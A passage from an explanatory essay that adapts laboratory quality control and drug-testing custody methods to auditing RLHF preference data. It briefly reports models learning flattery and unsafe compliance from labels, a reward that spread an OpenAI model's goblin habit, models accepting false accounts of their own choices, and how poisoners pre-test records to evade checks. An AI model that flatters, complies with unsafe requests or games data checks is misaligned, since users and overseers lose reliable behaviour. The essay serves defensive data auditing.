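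Yilmaz and colleagues compared each patient's result with that patient's earlier one instead. Their method, the moving percentage of failed delta checks, uses the last 20 patients who have an earlier creatinine result. A rise of more than 19 per cent counts as +1, a fall of more than 19 per cent as −1 and any smaller change as 0. The program expresses the sum as a percentage of 20 and raises an alarm when that percentage passes +35 or −30 three times in a row.

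This can detect a 15 per cent error even though a single delta check allows a change of 19 per cent. Among stable, healthy patients, whose results vary as the formula assumes, fewer than 1 per cent should show a rise of more than 19 per cent. If the analyser adds 15 per cent to every result, a natural rise of about 4 per cent is enough to reach the limit, and roughly 30 per cent of patients will exceed it. The plus and minus signs matter because 17 per cent of real patients failed the check even without an analyser error. Many of those rises and falls cancel out, while an analyser error shifts results in one direction.

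When Yilmaz and colleagues added 15 per cent to the results, a median of 34 patients were tested before an alarm, compared with 29 when they subtracted 15 per cent. The method found 96 per cent of the errors but raised false alarms in 8 of 55 stretches of error-free data. The researchers appear to have set the limits using the same week of results they tested the method on, so it could perform worse on new data.

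Yilmaz and colleagues also pooled results from four analysers, so results from the other three would dilute an error in only one. When an alarm comes, a specialist gets a text message and sorts the results by analyser, which takes about five minutes. The researchers think it would be better to monitor each machine separately.

### A worked example with preference pairs

Preference labels have two possible values, so an auditor would track the percentage of labels with one of them. *Patient-based quality control for glucometers* (Lim, Badrick and Loh, 2020) tested a similar method for portable glucose meters, using a running count of positive results as an alternative to routine controls.

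Suppose annotators normally choose the longer response in 60 per cent of pairs, and labels arrive in batches of 500. The standard deviation of the share in one batch is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{500}} = 0.022$$

With a weight of 0.2 and limits of three standard deviations, a chart that has been running for a while has limits of $0.60 \pm 3 \times 0.022 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or 0.578 and 0.622. Now the true share rises to 65 per cent:

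| Batches since the shift | Share choosing the longer response | Weighted average | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.600 | No |
| 1 | 65% | 0.610 | No |
| 2 | 65% | 0.618 | No |
| 3 | 65% | 0.624 | Yes |

Real batches fluctuate by a couple of percentage points, so the alarm might come a batch or two earlier or later. By the third batch, annotators have labelled 1,500 pairs under the new conditions. If nobody noticed the change, the gap a reward model learns in favour of length would eventually grow from $\log(0.60/0.40)$, or 0.41, to 0.62.

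A single flipped label changes the share in its batch by 0.2 percentage points and the weighted average by 0.04, far too little to trigger an alarm. Even frequent random flips can go unnoticed, because flipping 5 per cent of labels lowers the share only from 60 to 59 per cent. If a faulty interface reverses a fifth of the labels, the share falls to 56 per cent, and the alarm should come at about the fourth batch.

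A change in prompts is the equivalent of a change in patients. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 70 per cent of coding pairs and 55 per cent of all others. If a third of the pairs are about coding, annotators choose the longer response in 60 per cent of pairs overall. If coding rises to two thirds, that share rises to 65 per cent and the chart raises an alarm, although no annotator's behaviour has changed. As in the regression-adjusted method, the auditor can predict the share from the topics in each batch and track the difference between the actual and predicted shares.

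### What to track

Length is only one quantity that could drift. The table suggests others that an auditor can calculate from the labels and their provenance records.

| Quantity | What a shift might mean |
|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the annotator chose the left-hand response | The interface is swapping sides, or annotators have stopped reading |
| Share in which the response that agrees with the user won | Annotators are rewarding flattery more often |
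| Share in which a refusal beat an answer | Annotators are reading the safety rules differently |
| Share in which a fixed reward model prefers the rejected response | More slips, harder pairs or different annotators |
| Share of known-answer items labelled correctly | Careless work or a software fault |
| Median time per pair | Tiredness, or annotators who let an AI model choose for them |

The left-hand share is especially useful because the auditor knows its correct value in advance. If the program shuffles the responses, the share should be 50 per cent regardless of the topic or people's preferences. For most of the other quantities, the only baseline is what annotators did before.

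It makes sense to calculate each quantity separately for every annotator, source (such as a labelling company or model) and version of the instructions, because a pooled average can hide a change in one of them. For example, if one of ten equal-sized sources moves from 60 to 65 per cent, the pooled share rises only to 60.5 per cent and does not reach the limit.

But smaller groups have noisier averages. With 50 labels per batch from one annotator, the limits widen to 0.53 and 0.67. A shift to 65 per cent stays inside them, while a shift to 80 per cent should cause an alarm at the second batch. More charts also mean more false alarms. With these settings, an unchanged process triggers a false alarm on its chart about once every 500 to 600 batches, so an auditor with 200 charts would see one about every third batch. Wider limits on the individual charts would make false alarms less frequent.

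Duan and colleagues also point out that studies of separate charts for hospital patients and outpatients counted only the patients in the affected group, which made the charts seem to react faster than they did. An auditor who tests a chart for one source with planted errors should likewise count all the labels that arrive before the alarm, including those from other sources that might share the fault.

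Sources can also be checked against each other. In *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined averages for selected hospital departments with the ratios between analysers. If two analysers receive similar patients, a change in the patients should move both averages and leave the ratio about the same. Likewise, if two labelling companies draw pairs at random from the same queue, a change in topics should affect both equally, so a growing gap between them would point to the annotators, the instructions or the software.

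### Biases present from the start

All these charts compare new records with a period assumed to be free of errors, so they miss a bias already present in the first batch. Duan and colleagues write that laboratories have no well-established way to know which past data was free of errors. An auditor therefore has to check what the labels reward, as well as whether that has changed.

One approach is to list suspected biases and measure each, but this finds only what someone thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, let a program find the candidates:

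1. Convert both responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference with a few features. Here it used about four out of 32 for each pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it describe the difference in words. Discard descriptions that don't fit other pairs.
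4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, while holding length constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models. In the LMArena votes, the largest effect came from refusing, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were correct, and the other response often contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets would be training on contradictory preferences, although each dataset could look stable on its own chart.

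Movva and colleagues then reversed up to 1,000 of the LMArena labels in which this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public test, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. The voters seem to have preferred the unsafe answers, so the original labels were probably not slips. Reversing them may be right for safety, but it is a policy decision to overrule the voters, not a correction of errors.

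The descriptions also need careful reading. In one dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the responses had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. The annotators were probably not hostile to environmentalism, since three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere. The features also captured only two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so some of what a model can learn from the labels remains undescribed.

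In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) checked whether such findings predict what a model will learn. They also used sparse autoencoders, but grouped related features into concepts and related pairs into topics. For each topic, they measured how much more often a concept appeared in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and tested statistically whether this gap differed from the gap in the rest of the data. They kept only results that had the same direction in both halves of the dataset.

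Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to Dolci, a public dataset, and then trained a model on it with DPO. The method's predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much the concepts changed in the model's answers. A second version, designed to find effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58 per cent, perhaps because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The researchers found that some of Dolci's labels reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests than it had before the training. They also found labels that reward flattery in answers about speculative physics.

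Comparing each topic with the rest of the data removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as a general preference for length. This helps isolate local problems, but it would also hide a preference for flattery that was equally strong on every topic. The comparison therefore complements Movva and colleagues' estimates, which cover the whole dataset and can detect such a preference.

In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted a trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, in the training data for 5 per cent of prompts. (The next section covers a real case of creature words at OpenAI.) The models learned the traits, and several remedies reduced them. But the researchers already knew which trait to remove and did not test whether their search would have found it. The search's sensitivity is therefore unknown, though the same planted data could be used to measure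 it.

### Could annotators' stress bias their labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a cause of systematic mislabelling that nobody has yet tested. Some annotators spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide, often with low pay and little support. The hypothesis is that sustained strain makes them prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation, and that models then learn to respond this way. It makes five predictions:

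1. The longer annotators are exposed to distressing material, the more they prefer validating responses.
2. Affected models show the pattern mainly when users are distressed or lonely, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with annotators who worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. Affected models validate more and are slower to suggest coping strategies or other help.
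5. When a prompt is on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models more often engage with the user.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that this has happened. The reports of strain come mainly from content moderation, and it isn't clear how many of those workers also label preferences. The last four predictions are about model behavior, which could have other causes, such as a company's decision to build a warmer assistant. The first prediction is the most direct test, but it requires annotators' work histories, which companies keep private.

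A calculation in the proposal, using illustrative rather than measured inputs, shows why a modest effect could matter. If strain affects 20 per cent of labels and makes the validating response 15 percentage points more likely to win, its overall share of wins rises from 50 to 53 per cent. A reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.12 in that response's favour. If $\beta$, the constant that holds a model near its starting point, is 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the validating response by $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or 3.3.

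A developer could look for such a change with the chart described above. If the share on emotional prompts suddenly rose from 50 to 53 per cent, the chart should signal an alarm at about the seventh batch of 500. The developer would then compare the share with indirect signs of strain, such as time on task, breaks and how many sensitive prompts each annotator had recently seen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, or if annotators did not drift within a session. Even a clear drift within a session could come from ordinary tiredness, so establishing the cause would require a controlled experiment.

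### No reference material, and deliberate changes

Control samples work because the laboratory knows what the result should be. Preference data has no certified equivalent, such as a pair of responses whose helpfulness an outside body has measured. Known-answer items come closest, but most of them are easy, so they may not reveal drift on difficult pairs.

A partial substitute is a fixed set of ordinary pairs that annotators relabel every month. The pairs stay the same, so a change in the prompts can't explain a change in the results. But relabelling can show only that preferences have changed, not which preferences were right.

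Sometimes a developer intends the labels to change. If new instructions tell annotators to stop rewarding unnecessary length, the share of labels favoring the longer response should fall, and the chart will raise an alarm. Recording the date of the change helps, but a real fault could begin on the same day. If the developer then sets a new baseline without further checks, that baseline will include the fault.

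A better approach is to estimate the size of the intended effect beforehand. The developer could give the same 500 pairs to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, one with the old instructions and one with the new. If the longer response wins 60 per cent of the time under the old instructions and 52 per cent under the new, its share of wins in ordinary work should fall by about eight points, give or take the sampling error. If it falls by 15, the new instructions probably don't explain the whole drop.

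## Investigating a flag and correcting the damage

After a flag or an alarm, someone has to find out what went wrong, correct the affected records and remove the cause. Laboratories do this work in an established order, and most of their procedure also suits training data until a model has been trained on the wrong labels.

### From a flag to a corrected report

The laboratory first holds the result so that no doctor acts on it. Lenicek Krleza and colleagues say that after a failed delta check, staff should look for a medical explanation in the patient's notes or ask the doctor. Staff should also inspect the current and previous tubes for clots, burst cells and labelling errors, and measure both samples again. If they still can't explain the difference, they should check the analyser. They should leave a doubtful result off the report and add a comment explaining why.

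Measuring the same tube again can't reveal a mix-up, so laboratories often ask for a new sample. In the delta check survey that Ford covered, these requests made up about 48 per cent of laboratories' actions on suspected problems. The delta check failed again for 69 per cent of the new samples. Some of these patients' results had probably changed for medical reasons, and in other cases the earlier sample used for comparison may have been faulty.

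Laboratories rarely let staff relabel the original tube. The hospital in *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* forbade it except for irreplaceable specimens, such as spinal fluid. For those, someone had to come to the laboratory, identify the specimen in person and sign an incident record. In a Chinese survey, *Haematology specimen acceptability*, laboratories asked for a new specimen in 84 per cent of 11,447 rejections and for a new label in only 4 per cent. But most of the rejected specimens had clotted or were too small, so relabelling would not have helped.

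If a wrong result has already gone out, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the laboratory to notify the person who ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep copies of both versions.

*Beyond the Numbers* (Berihun, Jaleta and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Dallas where this sequence failed at the first step. Several magnesium results failed their delta checks within a short time, and a technologist stopped testing on the analyser. Another operator restarted it by mistake, and the laboratory continued to report wrong results. Staff later retested 93 samples on a different analyser and found that 59 of the original results had been too high, by up to 147 per cent. They corrected all 59 reports, and only one patient needed follow-up.

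The repair also took several attempts. Waste fluid containing magnesium had flowed back into the analyser's wash station, and a broken part left the measuring vessels wet. Replacing the part did not help. Recalibrating the analyser brought the control samples back within their limits, but patients' results were still too high because staff had calibrated it with a contaminated pack of reagent. A new pack and a second calibration solved the problem. An auditor who repairs a labelling interface should likewise test it on real pairs, not only on known-answer items.

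### How Mayo Clinic looks for other affected patients

If the cause of an error could have affected other patients, the laboratory does a look-back, which is a search of its past results for those patients. *Finding and fixing large-scale laboratory errors* (Ford, 2013) reports that Mayo Clinic's central clinical laboratory issued more than 5.5 million results in one year and recorded 2,053 events, meaning errors or planned actions that staff did not complete as intended. Of these, 693 required revised results, and 15 affected more than 20 patients. Errors this large were under 1 per cent of events, but they can last from an hour to several years.

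Mayo's staff work through a checklist with six stages:

1. Establish what the error is, what caused it and how long it has lasted.
2. Prevent further errors by removing the cause, stopping the test or switching to another method.
3. Find out how many patients the error affected and what a doctor might have done because of it.
4. Decide which reports to revise, whom to notify and whether to offer new tests.
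5. Consider who else needs to know, such as managers, insurers and regulators.
6. Check whether the error could happen again, and whether the same cause could affect other tests.

Staff often move back and forth between the stages, since they rarely understand the error fully at first. In one case, a patient's chloride was extremely high, but the levels of other salts didn't fit that result. Repeating the test gave the same number. A junior doctor asked the laboratory about it, and staff noticed that the emergency laboratory's results were high while the central laboratory's were normal. A common over-the-counter medicine was interfering with one type of analyser. The manufacturer's leaflet said the medicine caused no significant interference, so the staff added it to samples to check.

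Staff could not repair the analyser, so the emergency laboratory began sending samples with high chloride or a low or negative anion gap to the central laboratory. A falsely high chloride can push the gap below zero. To find earlier results that might be wrong, staff searched for high chloride in patients known to be taking the medicine, and contacted those patients' doctors. They also told all clinical staff about the problem in a newsletter.

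### The same steps for preference data

This table is a proposal based on the laboratory's sequence. No one appears to have tested it as a whole.

| In the laboratory | For preference data | What the auditor has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the result | Quarantine the record or its batch | Whether training waits or continues without it |
| Inspect the specimen | Read the pair and its provenance record | Whether a software fault already explains the flag |
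| Repeat the test | Run the check again | Whether to use the same model or a different one |
| Draw a new sample | Ask other people for a new label | Whether they see the old label |
| Correct the report | Issue a new version of the dataset | Whether to flip, drop or down-weight the record |
| Find other patients | Search the rest of the batch and related batches | How far back to go |
| Remove the cause | Repair the interface, instructions or reward | How to confirm that the repair worked |

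Setting aside one pair has almost no effect on training, but setting aside a batch can delay it. If a run has already started, the developer can save a copy of the model before it trains on the suspect batch and continue with the other data. Software should enforce the quarantine, because a script that reads every file in a folder could undo it as easily as the second operator did in Dallas.

In the look-back, an auditor can combine a symptom with an exposure, as Mayo's staff did. A search for high chloride alone would have found many patients who really had it, and a search for the medicine alone would have found everyone who took it. If a flag leads to a faulty build of the labelling interface, the exposed records are all records labelled with that build, and the symptom is a mismatch between the logged choice and the final label. If no log exists, the auditor can relabel samples from earlier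 and later batches until the reversal rate returns to its usual level.

### What a reviewer should see

A new label is useful only if the old one doesn't influence it. In Wu's experiment, people did not object to 91 per cent of swapped choices, which suggests how strong that influence can be. The page that asked for their reasons showed only the swapped response, so they had nothing to compare it with. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps, though nine of those 39 described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The reasons participants gave for choices they hadn't made were as long as those they gave for their real choices.

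Wu also tested 15 language models on 200 pairs each. Each model chose a response and explained why. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for choosing the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. When the models' first answer was only a letter, four became significantly more likely to accept the false choice. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models corrected the experimenter almost every time, whether or not they had given reasons.

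Open pressure changed the models' choices much more often than a false reminder did. When the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better, the median model switched in 91 per cent of cases. None of the 15 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may switch less often. Still, an auditor who uses a model as a reviewer should start a new conversation, leave out the old label and avoid hinting that the label is wrong.

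Wu's participants thought they were looking at their own choice, but a reviewer usually sees someone else's. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this more common situation with 410 people who assigned themes to quotes from community discussions. Five people read each quote. Readers who saw no suggestions chose, by majority, 40 per cent of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81 to 87 per cent. An audit that showed reviewers the old labels could therefore find few errors just because the reviewers went along with them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that image annotators also accept proposed labels too readily.

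The effort it takes to object also affects what reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so its overall accuracy barely changed. A bonus for accuracy made no difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures but only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules, so even attentive reviewers may miss the harder mistakes.

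A reviewer should therefore see the prompt and both responses in a new random order, without the old label, the check's score or the reason for the flag. The form should take the same amount of work whichever response the reviewer prefers, and allow the answer that both are bad. It should save the choice before showing anything else. Someone else can then compare the old and new labels and read any rationale saved with the old one. Mixing in some unflagged pairs provides a baseline. If reviewers reverse 30 per cent of both flagged and unflagged labels, the check is no better than picking pairs at random.

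One reviewer is often not enough to establish that a flagged label is wrong. Suppose a third of the flagged labels are wrong and each reviewer picks the worse response a quarter of the time. If one reviewer contradicts a flagged label, the probability that the label is wrong rises to 60 per cent. If a majority of five independent reviewers contradicts it, the probability is 81 per cent.

### Flip, drop or down-weight

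Let $p$ be the probability, after review, that a label is the wrong way round. The label pushes training in the right direction with probability $1-p$ and in the wrong direction with probability $p$, so its average push is

$$(1-p) - p = 1-2p$$

An auditor could weight each record in training by one minus twice the chance that its label is wrong. A record with a 10 per cent chance of a wrong label gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a 40 per cent chance gets 0.2. At 50 per cent the weight is zero, which amounts to dropping the record. Above 50 per cent it is negative, which amounts to flipping the label. Flipping every flagged label without review is a bad idea if only a third of the flags are right, because flipping 300 labels would then correct 100 and spoil 200.

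The formula is too favourable to flipping because it assumes that one response is clearly better. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets. The same model was trained with DPO on each cleaned version, and a separate reward model scored its answers. Five of the methods came in two versions, one that removed suspect pairs and one that flipped them. Removing gave the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping scored lower than training on the uncleaned data in 17 of the 20 cases, while removing did so in seven.

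The best method overall was a vote among six reward models, which removed a pair if more than half of them preferred the rejected response. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5. Reversing the labels on the same pairs instead lowered it to 3.2. To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the vote had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Reversing the label doesn't improve such a pair, and some of the labels were correct. Nobody had verified the labels, so we can't tell from the experiment how many false alarms each method raised.

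If the log shows that software reversed the annotator's choice, flipping the label is the right repair because it restores the original judgement. If the only evidence is that a model's prediction differs from the label, dropping or down-weighting the pair is safer.

### Rare records are the first to go

Dropping flagged records often helps on average, even if some of them are correct. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) explains that wrong labels often do more harm than the extra data does good. But correct records on rare subjects are more likely to be dropped than other correct records, because most checks look for unusual records.

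Suppose a dataset has 10,000 correct records, of which 100 are about a rare subject. A check flags 5 per cent of the ordinary records and 60 per cent of the rare ones. Dropping every flagged record removes 555 records, under 6 per cent of the total, but 60 of the 100 rare ones. The loss would hardly show in a test of overall accuracy. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear from a filtered dataset altogether.

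*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) found a milder version of this in data for construction robots. A filter meant to remove poor annotations of people's posture had selectively rejected one group of poses. This was hard to prove because the labels used to identify those poses were themselves unreliable and a simple audit proved unsound, but other measurements supported the finding.

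Automatically correcting rare records is not a safe alternative to dropping them. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that standard correction methods do worse on rare classes and can add new errors to them. An auditor should therefore count the dropped records by topic, language and annotator, and have people read the flagged records from any group that loses far more than average.

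### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

A cause can be hard to find when no single record looks wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody was very alarmed, because a single use of either word in an answer is harmless.

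Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It first counted the mentions by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as all other responses. The instructions for that personality called for playful language, which explained some of the difference but not why the numbers had grown from one model to the next.

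The researchers therefore looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a program scores the model's answers. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined.

But goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only when the instructions were present. This suggests that the behavior spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them. Training a copy of the model without the reward would have been a stricter test, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

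The habit could also spread through training data, because developers reuse some of a model's answers for fine-tuning. If the reward favours answers that mention goblins, more of those answers end up in the data, and the next round of training makes the model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would have deleted sound records.

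OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after Nerdy was retired. However, GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Staff noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

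### Repairing a model that has already learned the error

A laboratory can withdraw a wrong report and issue a new one. A developer can delete a wrong record from a dataset just as easily, but what the model learned from it remains. Each training step changes the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t, d_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the data used in step $t$, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Every later step starts from the parameters this one produced, so leaving out $d_t$ would have changed all the later steps too. Subtracting this step's change afterwards would therefore not give the model that training without $d_t$ would have produced.

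OpenAI did not compare possible remedies for GPT-5.5, so this comparison is based mostly on how training works. Retraining is the most thorough remedy. It can start from a copy of the model saved before training on the faulty data, so it takes fairly little work if the fault is in a small preference dataset used near the end. If the fault entered early, the developer has to repeat much more of the training. The new data must also exclude answers written by the affected model, or the retrained model will learn the habit again. To find those answers, the developer needs a provenance record showing which model wrote each one.

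Further training starts from the finished model and adds examples of the desired behaviour, such as pairs in which a plain answer is ranked above one that mentions a goblin. It usually costs less, but it counteracts the habit without removing its source from the model's training history. The habit could persist in situations that the new examples don't cover. The model could also overcorrect and avoid goblins when someone asks about folklore.

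An instruction given to the model at the time of use takes effect immediately and is easy to withdraw, but it works only where it is present. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove its instruction about goblins. An instruction can also make a fault harder to monitor, because the model's answers look normal while its underlying tendency is unchanged. That is acceptable when the fault is mentioning goblins, but it would not be enough for a model that had learned to help with dangerous requests, since people who wanted such help would look for ways around the instruction.

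For a serious fault, the developer can withdraw the model and return to the previous version while retraining. This is the closest equivalent to revoking a laboratory report, but users lose the newer model's improvements. Withdrawing the model also does not correct answers that people have already acted on, so the developer may still need to notify those people, as Mayo's staff notified doctors.

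## Checking data that someone may have tampered with

Hospital laboratories design their checks to find accidental errors, which they assume occur independently of the check. A phlebotomist who confuses two patients doesn't pick two with matching haemoglobin, and an annotator who mislabels a pair by accident doesn't pick one that is hard for the reward model. The share of planted errors that a check catches is therefore a fair guide to the share of future mistakes it will catch.

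With poisoned data, this reasoning breaks down in four steps:

1. The person who writes the records can often guess how the check works, since many methods and programs are public.
2. That person can write more records than needed, run a similar check on them and submit only those that pass.
3. The real check then finds a smaller share of the submitted records than it found of the planted errors. Suppose it would flag 80 of 100 candidates, and the saboteur's imperfect copy finds 60 of those 80. Of the 40 records left, the real check flags 20, so its sensitivity has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent. With an exact copy it would fall to zero.
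4. A poisoned batch may then produce as few flags as a clean one, so a low flag rate proves little.

The odds rule shows that a low flag rate is only weak evidence against poisoning. Suppose a batch has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, and 95 per cent of clean batches have a low flag rate. If the fault would be an honest one, and only 5 per cent of batches with honest faults have a low rate, then a low rate cuts the probability of a fault to 0.05 per cent. If the fault would be poisoning, and 90 per cent of poisoned batches have a low rate, the probability falls only to 0.95 per cent.

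Watching averages doesn't solve the problem, because 250 records in a million can change a share by at most 0.025 percentage points. Laboratories that test employees and athletes for drugs are a better model, since they expect some of the people they test to cheat.

### Custody and validity tests

A chain of custody is a record of everyone who held a specimen between its collection and the result. When an American truck driver gives a urine specimen, the chain begins with a collector, who asks for photo identification, has the driver empty their pockets and wash their hands, and removes anything that could dilute or contaminate the urine. The collector takes the specimen's temperature within four minutes, then labels and secures it while the driver watches. A custody form records its transfer to the laboratory.

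*Drug Testing* (Kutz, 2007) describes an undercover test of this system by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Investigators posing as drivers visited 24 collection sites. Every site asked for identification and accepted a forged licence, and 22 sites broke at least one of the other rules. The investigators added a chemical to four specimens and handed in synthetic urine for four others. Nobody detected any of the eight, including one synthetic specimen handed in at a site that had followed every rule tested.

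The procedure did expose one irregularity. The laboratory noticed that a collector had combined urine from two visits about an hour apart, and it cancelled the test. A chain of custody is good for revealing what happened to a specimen after the collector received it, but it can't show that the specimen was genuine to begin with.

Specimen validity tests address that gap by measuring whether the liquid is consistent with human urine. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) requires laboratories to measure creatinine and acidity and to test for oxidising chemicals, which can destroy traces of drugs. If creatinine is low, they must also measure specific gravity, the density compared with water. DOT counts a specimen as substituted if its creatinine is below 2 milligrams per decilitre and its specific gravity is at most 1.0010 or at least 1.0200. This is a plausibility rule like those for blood,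 but it is public, so someone planning to tamper with a specimen can read it.

When the investigators went undercover, validity tests were optional for truck drivers, so the laboratories may not have run them. Later studies did run them. *Can synthetic urine replace authentic urine to "beat" workplace drug testing?* (2019) tested eight synthetic products using the US Army's procedures. All eight passed the validity tests, but five were recognisable by physical observation. *Update on Urine Adulterants and Synthetic Urine Samples* also found that the standard tests missed synthetic urine, while testing for a wider panel of substances detected it well. Of the three chemicals added in that study, two were active, and tests for oxidants detected both. Validity tests therefore seem better at detecting contamination than at detecting a good imitation.

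Officials told the undercover team that makers of such products monitor the government's published test standards and change their formulas to avoid detection. *Advances in testing for sample manipulation in clinical and forensic toxicology* (Wissenbach and Steuer, 2023) concludes that synthetic urine still has no simple and reliable marker. It cites a study of more than 21,000 specimens that found manipulation in about 1 per cent of workplace samples and 3.8 per cent of those from court cases. Those figures include only the manipulation that the tests detected.

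The same uncertainty affects trends. Quest Diagnostics' *Drug Testing Index* (2026) shows that the share of substituted specimens in the general American workforce rose from 0.015 per cent in 2022 to 0.11 per cent in 2023, then fell to 0.03 per cent in 2025. Fewer people may have cheated after 2023, or they may have bought better products, and we can't tell which from the flag rate alone.

### The same controls for training data

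For a dataset, the chain of custody would start when a contributor delivers the records. The contributor signs a list of their content hashes, and the developer sends a copy of the list to someone who has no access to the data. Each later handler recomputes the hashes before passing the files on. This protects against more than the provenance fields described earlier, because an insider who can edit both a record and its log could make the two agree. Checking against the outside copy will reveal any change to a listed record, but it can't reveal whether an annotator deliberately chose the harmful response before the records were delivered.

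The equivalent of a validity test would look for signs that a record came from the process that supposedly produced it. Wissenbach and Steuer describe a urine sample that contained the painkiller hydrocodone but none of the substances the body turns it into, which showed that the drug had never passed through a body. Someone had apparently diluted the urine and crushed a pill into it.

A preference label should likewise come with traces of the work behind it. The interface can record how long both responses were on screen, whether the annotator scrolled to the end and when they clicked. If an annotator judged two long answers in three seconds, the label probably came from a script or a guess. If a response supposedly came from a certain model, that model's logs should contain it. These tests could expose fake accounts and inserted records, but not a saboteur who reads every pair and then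 chooses the wrong answer. People who know about the tests could also fake the traces, as the history of synthetic urine suggests.

Observing sample collection directly is stricter. According to the National Laboratory Certification Program's *An Introduction to Specimen Validity Testing in Workplace Drug Testing* (2025), American workplace programmes don't require validity tests for saliva, because someone observes every collection. Doping control also uses direct observation for urine, yet *Identification of Synthetic Urine* notes that altered samples still occasionally reach the laboratories. A developer could have annotators label the most sensitive pairs under supervision and on locked-down computers. That would make it harder to use a script or lend someone an account, but a supervisor can't see why an annotator prefers a response.

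### The sealed second bottle

In workplace drug testing, the collector divides the urine between two bottles. If the first laboratory reports that the specimen was substituted, a second laboratory can test the other bottle. The U.S. Department of Transportation requires the second laboratory to use the confirmatory tests for creatinine and specific gravity and apply the same limits as the first.

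Unlike the two blood samples taken before a transfusion, both bottles contain the same liquid, so their results will match even if the donor brought it from home. Testing the second bottle can reveal a mistake or tampering that affected only the first, which protects an honest donor from a false accusation.

The second bottle gives less protection against a dishonest donor, because nobody needs to open it if the first bottle passes. Kutz describes three sites where the collector filled only one bottle. The results still counted because that bottle had passed.

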